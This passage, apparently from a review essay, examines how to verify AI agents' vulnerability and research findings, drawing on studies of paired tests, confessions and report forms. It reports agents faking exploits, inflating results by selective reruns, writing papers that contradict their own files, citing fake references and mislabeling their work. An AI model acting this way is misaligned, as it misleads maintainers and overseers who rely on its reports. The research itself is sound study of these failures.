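A paired test runs the same proof of concept on a vulnerable version of the program and on a fixed version that is otherwise as similar as possible. The proof of concept should work only on the vulnerable version. For the download page, it should retrieve the planted secret when the page has no check and fail when the helper function is in place.

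In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) used this test to audit 102 attempts by an AI system to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Each attempt came with its own success check. Chen got results on the fixed version for 30 attempts that had shown a sign of success, and 20 of them showed the same sign there. Chen also tried harmless input in 19 cases, and seven still reported success.

One script was supposed to reproduce a flaw in OpenSSL that an attacker triggers with a malformed message. Instead, it called one of OpenSSL's functions with an empty value, which crashes the fixed version too. A comment in the script read "simulate vulnerability".

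Chen estimates that the built-in checks recognised 60% of real reproductions but also accepted 55% of false ones. In the example with 20,000 candidates, such a check would accept 60 real vulnerabilities and about 10,945 false ones. Only 0.55% of the accepted candidates would be real, compared with 0.50% of all candidates. This check would therefore be far worse than the human reviewer, even though it runs code. The checks also missed real successes, such as a working attack on the logging library Log4j that never created the marker file the check looked for.

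Chen calls these results exploratory, and the case-level figures come almost entirely from one benchmark. The figure of 20 out of 30 may also be too high, because some "fixed" versions relied on outdated package archives that lacked the fix and may still have contained the bug.

Other checks can perform much better. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents with its own executable probes, replayed exploits from 124 runs that had triggered a probe. In 120 of those runs, at least one exploit behaved differently on the vulnerable and fixed versions. The paper warns that this is not a false-positive rate, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

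A newly found bug has no fixed version yet, so the system in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) has a model write a small fix. The system checks that the proof of concept stops working when the fix is applied and works again when the fix is removed. This shows that the fix made the difference, but a change that broke the whole download page would also pass. The tester should also check that visitors can still download manuals from the fixed version.

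A proof of concept that fails a paired test can still reveal a real problem. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) found inputs that crashed the fixed version because it was still vulnerable. Such an input doesn't support the original claim, but it deserves its own report. A pass also doesn't prove that the agent's explanation is right. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that its paired test compares only how the program exits, so a pass can make an agent more confident in a wrong explanation of the bug.

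### Proofs of concept that prove nothing

An agent that writes its own test can fabricate the proof as well as the finding. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*. Their system, PoC-Gym, had models write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. To pass, a proof of concept had to finish normally and print a success marker. In some runs, it also had to execute a particular line of the program. The models had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure.

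Tests passed in 116 of 338 runs. The researchers then recorded which parts of the program each test had executed and compared them with the known location of the vulnerability. Only 65 of the 116 tests had reached it, so the other 51 (44%) could not have demonstrated the vulnerability. The number that did demonstrate it may be lower than 65, because a test can run the vulnerable code without exploiting it.

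The researchers examined the failures by hand and found five recurring errors. The table illustrates them with invented tests of the download page.

| Error | What the test does | Example | A control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded result | Creates the expected result itself | Writes a fake password file, then "finds" it | Plant a secret that the agent doesn't know |
| Simulation | Attacks its own imitation of the program | Attacks a copy of the page without the helper function | Record which of the project's functions run |
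| Bad validation | Reports success whatever happens | Prints "vulnerable" whenever the server answers | Send a harmless request and check that the test reports failure |
| Not malicious | Uses a feature as its designers intended | Logs in as an administrator and opens a file that administrators may read | Run the test on the fixed version |
| Force-try | Calls many functions until one gives a result | Tries every function with "file" in its name | Allow only requests that a visitor could send |

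In one case of simulation, the flaw was in plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks compressed files. The model wrote its own unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that instead of the library. In a case of bad validation, the test looked for a file that a successful attack would have created, but still printed a success message if the file was missing.

Gezgin and colleagues used only one control from the table, the record of what runs. The controls work best together. For example, a test could read the program's version number and print "vulnerable" only for the old version. This fake test would pass a paired test without attacking anything, but it could not return a planted secret.

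The experiment also offers some evidence on whether checking the exploit path helps. In 278 runs, the models received a source-to-sink path found by static analysis, and the test had to execute the sink. The other 60 runs provided no path.

| | No path | Path supplied and sink checked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 52 of 60 | 64 of 278 |
| Passing tests that missed the real vulnerability | 30 (58%) | 21 (33%) |
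| Cases in which a model reached the real vulnerability | 22 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

(Some of these counts follow from the published percentages. The last row counts each pairing of model and vulnerability once, although the models could try up to five paths for each.)

Supplying and checking a path made a passing test more trustworthy but did not help the models reach more real vulnerabilities. Some of the supplied paths were wrong, and a test could follow one and still pass without reaching the vulnerability. The researchers caution that the prompt and the passing criteria changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

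Bad proofs of concept are also common on public sites. *Death by 20k PoCs* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the company's staff accepted about 51% of the GitHub exploits they reviewed in recent years and about 45% so far in 2026. The company rejects exploits for various reasons, so these figures don't show how many were fabricated or written by AI.

### What a successful test leaves open

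A crash shows that something went wrong in a program, but not what an attacker could do with it. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, tests exploitation as a separate skill. Each task gives the agent an input that already triggers the bug, and the agent must produce a working exploit. The strongest models succeed on some of the tasks, but *ExploitGym* still describes exploitation as challenging.

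Agents can get different results from the same bug. On two *CyberBinGym* tasks involving the image-processing program GraphicsMagick, Claude retrieved a planted secret, while the coding agent Codex only made the program crash. If Codex had reported a crash, it would have described its own result honestly but understated what was possible. A claim that the bug gave access to secret data would have been correct only by luck, because the crash alone didn't demonstrate it.

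A test can also succeed because it starts from conditions that an attacker wouldn't have. One case is the maintainer's example of a proof of concept that calls an internal function directly. In Dolan-Gavitt's example, testers forget to change an application's default password, so the agent logs in as administrator and collects the secret. The secret is real and the checking program correctly accepts it, but the result doesn't show whether a properly configured installation is vulnerable. Testers should record the starting conditions, such as accounts, settings and network access, and compare them with the preconditions in the report.

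### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one because the agent may not have found the right input. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 web vulnerabilities that they had first reproduced themselves. It produced working proofs of concept for 8% of them when it had only the public description, 34% when it had the fix and the affected source files, and 72% with more context and better prompting. The vulnerabilities were the same each time, so most of the early failures came from missing information or poor prompts, though newer models may need less help.

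A failed attempt to reproduce a bug should lower confidence in the finding more when the method succeeds more often on real bugs. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real, and the method never succeeds on a false one. If the method reproduces 8% of real bugs, a failure lowers the chance only to 48%. If it reproduces 72%, a failure lowers the chance to 22%, which is still too high to dismiss a serious finding.

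Setting up the test can be the hardest part. Zhao and colleagues spent more than 600 hours building the environments for their 100 vulnerabilities. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, automated this work with several agents that rebuild the vulnerable software and write both an exploit and a check for it. Their system reproduced 428 of 841 published vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. Some failures may be due to incomplete or incorrect public records, but a team that deleted every finding such a system couldn't reproduce would probably lose many real problems.

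In one case from *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an agent reported a failed test well. It compared old and new versions of Expat, a library that reads XML files, and correctly worked out that the update protected against integer overflows, the type of bug found in lcms2. It then ran 41 test inputs, but none caused a crash or any difference between the versions. In its final report, the agent wrote that the code supported the finding but that nobody had shown how to trigger an overflow. A maintainer can act on both statements, and just "confirmed" or "rejected" would have left one out.

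### Keeping unresolved conditions in the report

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, from May 2026, builds this distinction into its verdicts. Its system, InfraScope, starts from a known vulnerability and looks for similar ones in other software for training and running AI models. A verification agent then gives each candidate one of four verdicts:

- Exploitable: the code supports a concrete attack.
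- Conditionally exploitable: the attack works only if stated conditions on the input hold.
- Library risk: the program depends on a risky library, but the agent found no way for an attacker to reach the danger.
- Non-exploitable: an attacker can't control the input or reach the code, an effective protection blocks the attack, or the problem doesn't match the known vulnerability.

If the first verdict suggests that an attack is possible and the program is safe to set up, the agent tries a proof of concept in a sandbox. If a test isn't feasible, the agent keeps the unresolved conditions in the report and its conclusion cautious. Readers can then tell whether a finding has no successful test because the attack failed or because the test couldn't be run.

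The researchers compared InfraScope with Claude Code and with CyberArk's Vulnhalla on 20 projects, and labelled every candidate by hand.

| System | True findings | False findings | False-report rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 23% | 35% |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 61% | 36% |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 62% | 14% |

Recall here is the share each system found of the 69 real problems reported by at least one of the three, so all three figures would be lower if the projects contain real problems that every system missed. InfraScope made far fewer false reports than Claude Code and found almost as many real problems. But it also searched the code differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sandbox or the four verdicts.

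InfraScope missed 45 of the real problems, mainly because its search closely followed the details of the known vulnerability, while the other two systems loosely followed the vulnerability's general type. The researchers had also limited it to three rounds per project, so it never reached some relevant files. When they raised the limit for one project, it found the candidates it had missed after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

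The seven false findings came mainly from a different problem. In several cases, the test correctly showed that the dangerous code could run, but running it was not a breach. One program let users run their own code in a notebook, as notebooks are meant to do. In another, the suspicious files came from the system's operator, not an attacker. A sandbox test can't settle such cases because the answer depends on what each person is supposed to be able to do. The agent needs the project's threat model to decide, and if the project has none, the report should list the question as unresolved.

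## Does the requirement work for findings that cannot be run?

AI agents also report many findings that have no exploit to run, such as conclusions from an experiment, claims about published research, criticisms of a program's design and accounts of their own mistakes. An agent can still justify these findings, but the required fields have to change.

| Finding | In place of the exploit path | In place of the preconditions | In place of the impact |
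|---|---|---|---|
| Research conclusion | The data and analysis that produced the result | Choice of data, number of attempts, fairness of the comparison | How far the conclusion extends beyond the experiment |
| Claim about the literature | The passage in the source | The conditions under which the source's result holds | What the agent concludes from the claim |
| Design comment in a code review | A case in which the design fails | The change or use that would lead to that case | What breaks, or how much extra work follows |
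| Report on the agent's own conduct | The logged actions | The instruction that applied | What the user received or lost |

*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which evidence resembles an exploit path. Each item of evidence consists of an action, the output the agent observed and a stored file such as a log. The system accepts a claim only after independent verification. A negative result supported by evidence is a valid outcome, so an agent whose experiment fails has something acceptable to report.

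Design comments are harder to check. Suppose every page on the company's website that opens a file has to call the helper function from the download example, and a reviewing agent comments that this is fragile. The failing case is a new page whose author forgets the call. Nobody can run a page that doesn't exist yet, but a maintainer can search the code for existing pages that lack the call. If there are none, the maintainer has to judge how likely the mistake is and whether preventing it is worth a rewrite. A written rule that all file access must go through one module would settle the matter, much as a standards committee could rule on the defects that Agarwal's agents found in the C++ standard. With a vaguer comment, such as "this code is badly organised", the maintainer has nothing to search for.

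### Research write-ups that claim too much

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and left out gains outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

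Both models' write-ups nevertheless implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups explained in detail how the methods worked, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on.

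Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The findings were still inflated, because the write-ups omitted the precondition that the score depended on picking the best of several runs. A field for "how the method works" would not have helped, because the models had already filled that part at length. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A form for research claims therefore needs a field for the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them.

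Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different kind of overstatement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

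One question was how to detect a change in the kind of data reaching a model. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this step "a huge leap". The failed tests were real, so a reader who checked the data and code would have found nothing wrong with them. The agent's error was to conclude more than the tests showed, just as an agent can turn a demonstrated crash into a claim of full takeover.

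Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The results may differ from those of Epoch AI's test because Epoch AI's models had to raise a score, while these agents could submit a negative result. The models also differed, so comparing the two studies can't establish the cause.

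### Numbers that don't match the files

In a larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents each wrote 39 computer science papers, 117 in total. Pairs of researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and results. The table also gives average review scores on a scale of 0 to 10, first from an AI tool that saw only the manuscript, then from three agents that could also open the files.

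| Agent | Papers that don't match the files | Papers with fake references | Score from manuscript only | Score with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

(The last column follows from the published differences.) A mismatch could be a number that differs from the logs or a component that the paper describes but the code lacks. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported comparisons the agent never ran.

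When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored between human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and those it had accepted (5.59). Scores for all three agents fell when reviewers could see the files. These were different reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. But no reviewer could have found an invented result by reading a self-consistent manuscript.

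Codex had by far the fewest mismatches, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run. Codex often disclosed this by labeling the papers pilot studies. An agent can therefore describe its work accurately even when that work provides too little evidence.

### Three ways for a citation to fail

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or supports a claim that is false. Each failure requires a different check.

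A database search usually settles whether a source exists. Zhang and colleagues told their agents that all references must be real, verifiable papers, and to save the text of key papers in a folder. The instruction did not prevent fake references, which appeared in 8% to 72% of papers, depending on the agent. Real papers cited with wrong authors or other wrong details also counted as fake. Every agent received the instruction, so the study can't show whether it reduced the problem.

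Support is harder to establish because someone has to read the passage. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured the share of cited claims that their sources supported, using a model small enough to run on a personal device. The share rose from 45% when the model saw 400 characters of each source to 58% when it saw 1,500. It rose from 37% to the same 58% when the researchers supplied the correct sources instead of letting the agent search for them. The benefit of longer excerpts is consistent with the Tencent study of static-analysis alarms, in which access to more code mattered more than the wording of the request. A larger model would probably do better, but it can't accurately cite a passage it hasn't seen.

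In systems with several agents, where one agent writes short notes on the sources and another writes the report from those notes, a claim can lose its support at either step. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tell human checkers to compare each sentence of a report with the notes, the plan and the list of sources. They warn that a search for the exact words can fail because the writer may have paraphrased. A sentence can also match a note that misrepresents its source, so it has to be traceable through the note to the original passage.

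If agents had to quote their sources word for word, a program could do part of this checking by searching the source for the quoted words. It would catch invented quotations immediately. But a real quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the source limits the result to one group of patients or one version of the software. Somebody has to read the surrounding text, which is also where the preconditions usually are.

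A claim can be false even if it is quoted in full context. Agarwal's citation of the result that Song later withdrew would have passed the first two checks, because Song's paper existed and did report that result. A link to the source lets a reader catch this kind of error, but only if the reader also looks for corrections and examines the underlying evidence.

### Plans and logs in place of a test

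For research, the closest equivalent to a planted secret is to compare a record that the agent can't rewrite with a plan that someone approved in advance. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes such a plan, called a study contract. It fixes the question, data, comparisons, measures, list of expected runs and evidence that each claim requires. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final record must account for all 24, and a repeated attempt does not count as a new run. Such a contract would have made the reruns in Epoch AI's test visible.

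Waks and Glocker illustrate the need for the contract with a study that lacks a certain results file, which is compulsory under one plan and optional under another. The finished study looks the same either way, so a reviewer who sees only the study can't tell whether anything is wrong.

They also ran a small test with eight pairs of studies, each with a sound version and a version with one planted fault. Eighteen AI judges saw one version at a time, without the approved requirements. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as a claim about other hospitals supported only by data from one, and 16 to 18 judges flagged each one. The other two faults were omissions. Two judges noticed a missing statement of how the data had been divided, and one noticed a missing results file. The judges did not approve any faulty study. When they missed a fault, they usually answered that they had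 too little information, which was sensible.

A program that had the approved plan caught all eight faults, but the comparison was not fair because Waks and Glocker wrote the cases themselves and gave the program the specific rule for each fault. Their test supports the narrower point that a reader finds contradictions more easily than omissions.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) reports a much larger effect from checking records. In its experiment, the rate of hallucinated claims was 100% with no checks. It fell to 25% when a program looked up the stored experiment records behind each claim, and to 0% when the system also had an approval step. Even Kimi Code did better than the 100% starting rate in the study of 117 papers, so other systems have less room to improve.

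These checks confirm that the agent did what it claims to have done, but not that the experiment was a good one or that its result supports the conclusion, so an agent that exactly follows a badly designed plan will pass. A strict plan could also stop an agent from responding to what it learns. Waks and Glocker therefore propose that the contract state in advance which changes the agent may make. Results from any other change would count as exploratory and support only a weaker claim.

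### Where expert judgement remains

The two rejected papers show that problems can remain even when the records are in order. David Africa, an author of the other original paper, objected that the agent had picked its main examples by hand and that it was unclear why they mattered. No log or plan could settle whether the examples matter, because that depends on what the field already knows and what would count as progress.

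The agents received similar criticism from AI reviewers before they finished. One reviewer warned that failed tests of six hand-designed statistics did not establish a general negative result, which was close to Nguyen's objection. But the reviewers listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not redesign the experiments. Africa found the resulting text "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agent had done.

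Asking for justification has a drawback when the underlying work is weak, because each added caveat can make a claim more accurate but the paper harder to use. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. The two authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which two committees of the NeurIPS conference judged the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Where a question needs this kind of judgement, a justification can show the expert what to consider, but two competent experts may still disagree.

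### Models that report their own failures

An agent's account of its own conduct is also a finding. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a structured version, which it calls a confession. After the main answer, the model writes a second output that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, states whether it met each one and why, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it marked the sentence-length objective as failed.

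During training, the model earns one reward for the answer and another for the honesty of the confession, and admitting a fault does not reduce the first. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a hard programming task. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance with a trick, so training on the tests alone favours the trick. Suppose also that the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool, so a false denial succeeds half the time. Honesty then earns more if the judge can verify an honest admission more than half the time, and the model can make its admission easy to verify by showing how the trick worked. If the model also lost its reward for the answer when it admitted the trick, staying silent could earn more.

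OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge, which counted words badly, to grade both answers and confessions. As the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, the judge became worse at detecting failed answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This was one narrow task, and the model's reasoning indicated that its counts might be wrong.

In a later comparison across several tests, training made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused them to fail an objective. Before training, they more often said they were unsure. Training changed little when no bad behaviour had occurred. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model correctly admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

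Without a reward for honesty, a model's reports of its own failures can vary widely between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had already learned to report failures and trained it 20 separate times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. A company that measured only the number of solved puzzles would not notice these differences in reporting.

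Models also admitted failure more often and more consistently when the researchers inserted the paragraph break that normally came before a failure report. Supplying the first words of a report had a larger effect, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make the reports any more consistent. A dedicated field for failures might work similarly, by giving the model a place to start reporting them.

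The same field could also produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each of four traits in 7 or 8 of 40 answers, while two Qwen models did so at most once per trait. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a comparison model with no implanted bad behaviour described specific, sinister-sounding goals whose details depended largely on the question. These models had not had OpenAI's confession training, but their answers show that an admission, like an exploit path, can be detailed and still baseless.

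*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further than OpenAI's confession training by placing the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training alters the same weights that produce the answers. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden goals.

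None of these methods lets a model report an error that it has not detected. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when the cause was genuine confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a philosopher's argument that climbers can't double-check their equipment only when they have made a mistake, because they would have to notice the mistake first. The paper adds that a language model may contain information about an error that it can't use when assessing its own work. In that case, better training or a tool that reads the model's internal activity might recover the information. If the model never had the information, making it more honest would not correct its report.

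Fluent self-criticism also doesn't show that a model understands its errors. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to identify a teenager's writing and later explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

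An outside record can catch some errors that a confession misses. A short program can count the words in every sentence of the letter, even if the model doesn't know that its labels are wrong. A log can show that an agent never opened a source it cites. But neither a log nor an honest confession would reveal a mistaken judgement, such as the belief that six failed tests rule out every detector, so a reviewer who knows the subject would need to check for those.

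## How would one test whether the requirement works?

To test the requirement, researchers have to change only the form that an agent fills in. Galea Curmi and Wilde used two prompts that differed in several ways, and they left a control of matched length to future work. In the experiment proposed here, the same agents search the same code with four forms, including a control of this kind. Reviewers then check the findings without knowing which form produced them.

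### Four forms

In every condition, a finding has a location in the code, a one-sentence claim, a severity score and the agent's confidence that the problem is real. The conditions differ in what else the agent writes.

| Condition | What the agent adds to each finding |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Nothing |
| Free explanation | An explanation in its own words, up to a length limit |
| Justification form | Impact, exploit path and preconditions, with the lines of code that support each |
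| Placebo form | Three fields of the same length that require no evidence for the finding |

On the placebo form for the file-download page, the agent might have to explain path traversal to a new developer, describe how projects usually fix it and write a release note. It can do all this without opening the helper function. If the placebo form lowers the false-report rate as much as the justification form does, the demand for evidence did not cause the drop.

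An improvement could easily come from a prompt's form rather than its content. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, gave small code models four more attempts at each of 40 hard programming tasks. With a prompt that described patterns in their errors, the models passed the public tests on 10 tasks. With a placebo prompt that had the same layout but no such content, they passed on 12. İşcan points out that this does not prove the two prompts equally good, but it shows why he requires a prompt to beat a placebo as well as the baseline.

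A form can improve results even if it doesn't ask for justification, so the control form must closely match the one that does. In *The Format Tax* (2026), two models solved more logic puzzles when they had to answer in a fixed format, because it made them reason in a separate field before answering. Prompts can be matched by length, for example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used control prompts with the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the real instruction.

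The wording of the fields also matters. Lin (2026, *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*) put correct definitions in the main prompt and wrong ones in the descriptions of a form's fields, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%. Models treat such descriptions as instructions, so a placebo field that mentions "exploitable code" could bring back part of the demand it is meant to leave out.

Every agent searches every target under every condition, in random order, with a new session and the same limits on steps and cost each time. The researchers log how many files the agent opens, because Ugare and Chandra's template made an agent take 2.8 times as many steps. If the justification form has a similar effect, an extra verdict-only run with a higher minimum number of steps would show whether more reading alone explains the gain.

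### Before or after the verdict

The second factor is when the agent fills in the fields. In the "before" version, it knows from the start which fields it must complete, and it completes them before deciding whether to report the problem. In the "after" version, it enters its findings first, then receives the form and may withdraw a finding while filling it in. The software stores the original entries, so the researchers can count the withdrawals.

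Lin's results suggest that the "before" version could matter even for models that already reason before they answer. The task was to sort short workplace messages into four categories with invented names. When the form required a reasoning field before the answer, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in the five setups that had room to improve. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own reasoning switched on, accuracy rose from 82% to 99%. Lin did not test a reasoning field after the answer, so the gain could come from having the field rather than from its position.

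*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that models did worse on mathematics when they had to reason and fill in a form at the same time, and recovered when they could reason freely first. All conditions should therefore allow working notes. Each of the three kinds of added text is tested both before and after the verdict, which makes seven combinations with the verdict-only report.

In all seven, the instructions state that an empty report is a valid result, and each field accepts "could not establish". *Prober.ai* (2026), a writing tutor, similarly lets its model leave a quotation field blank, and a program deletes any quotation that does not exactly match the student's essay. The same program could check quoted lines of code.

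Testers should log what the agent did before it returned an empty report, because an agent that reports nothing without looking has not filtered out any findings. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested agents on vulnerabilities from the code of their employer, Airbnb. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 40 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability, and in 12 cases it reported nothing without opening any files.

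### Choosing the targets

The targets should include known bugs with patched twins, code with no known bug, and bugs that have never been public.

A patched twin is the same code after the vulnerability is fixed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 265 pairs of vulnerable code and its patched twin from projects that include Firefox and OpenSSL. They settled 217 pairs with a paired test and a check that the proof of concept failed on the version before the bug. People judged the other 48.

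Twins are useful because an agent that reports the old bug in the repaired code has clearly made a false report. To count these reports, the reviewer should ask only whether a finding claims that the old bug is present. Yang and colleagues' judge instead credited a finding only if it described the bug and the bug was still in the code. Repaired code no longer contains the bug, so every agent scored zero there, including any that had wrongly reported it.

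The reviewer must also check that the agent's finding has the same cause as the actual bug, not just the same location. In 68% of the misses in that study, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the bug. For instance, a change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program later frees. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four described a memory leak and others described a logic error.

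Running an agent on code with no known bug tests how often it invents something when there may be nothing to find. The code may still have bugs nobody has found, so reviewers have to check each finding individually. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall for this reason. In one case, the agent missed the known vulnerability, which exposed private messages, but reported eight missing permission checks in the same service. All eight could be real, so counting them as false would have been wrong.

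Using non-public bugs limits the risk that a model remembers the answer from training. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe a way to collect them that many companies could copy. They took confirmed vulnerabilities from bug reports, penetration tests and their own engineers' findings, each linked to the change that fixed it. Each vulnerability had to be present in the code just before the fix and gone just after, and a model checked both versions. The agent never saw the original report. For the 40 code changes, one of them also confirmed by hand which change introduced the vulnerability, and they excluded vulnerabilities that took several changes to create.

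### Reviewing with the justification hidden, then shown

Reviewers first see only the location and the one-sentence claim, which look the same in every condition. They can read, build and run the code. Two of them independently decide whether the problem is real, false or undecided, and rate its severity. Then they see whatever else the agent wrote and may change their verdicts, as long as they name the new evidence.

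In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a similar procedure to check an agent that audits vulnerability labels. Two experts judged the cases behind 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing those decisions, then discussed their disagreements. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, which matters because even experts often disagree. Two earlier teams had labelled the same 70 functions by hand and agreed on 77% of them. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55.

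The team should decide in advance how much evidence makes a finding "confirmed". Galea Curmi and Wilde's six-level scale runs from an unchecked report to confirmation by the maintainers. The levels in between include a working proof of concept and, above that, one that also stops working once the code is patched. For this experiment, a working proof of concept is a sensible minimum wherever someone can write one.

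The change in reviewers' verdicts after they see the justification measures its effect on them. This change is most informative for known bugs and their twins, where the truth doesn't depend on the reviewers. Suppose reviewers accept 15 of 100 false findings before seeing the justification and 27 after. If the placebo text raises acceptance as much, any added prose makes false findings more convincing. If only the justification does, its specific but false details cause the increase.

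This procedure cannot measure how much time the form saves, because reviewers see the form only after they have studied the code. A random half of the findings should therefore go to other reviewers, who see the complete report from the start and record how many minutes they spend.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are the false-report rate and recall, and a known bug counts as found only if the agent reports the right cause. The experiment also measures the following:

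| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| False reports | Number of unconfirmed findings per target |
| Field truth | Share of confirmed findings in which a given field is true |
| Severity error | The agent's severity score minus the reviewers' score |
| Reviewer time | Total reviewing minutes divided by the number of confirmed findings |

Undecided findings count as unconfirmed, but the team should also publish results that exclude them. Reviewer time per confirmed finding can rise even when the false-report rate falls. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each report and confirm 80% of them, each confirmed finding takes 25 minutes. If a justification form raises the confirmed share to 88% but adds three minutes of reading per report, each confirmed finding takes 23 / 0.88, or about 26 minutes.

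To score a field, reviewers split it into separate claims and mark each as true, false or impossible to check. The path is true if every step exists in the code and leads to the next. The preconditions must be true and complete, which a tester can check by running the attack with only those conditions in place. The impact is true if a test produced it or the code clearly allows it.

A program can do some of this work if the agent must cite specific relations in the code. *VulnSAGE* (2026) judges alarms from static analysis. Its model cites such relations for each of its interpretations, and a checker looks them up in a map of the program. The system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects.

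For severity ratings, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) recommend in *Narratives Mislead* that tests record the direction of each error as well as its size. They had eight models, mostly from 2024, score 240 vulnerability reports. With every prompt they tried, each model scored at least 45% of the reports too high. The CVSS score combines several separate ratings, such as how much access the attacker needs, so reviewers should compare these too, because two errors could cancel out in the combined score. Reviewers should also publish how far they disagree with each other. When Feng and colleagues looked closely at four reports, the two published ratings differed for three.

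In one of those four cases, a report showed that users could change their email address without entering a password. A model inferred an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the report separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims, the same model scored it 4.2. The impact field should therefore have separate lines for demonstrated and suspected impact.

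### How many findings are enough?

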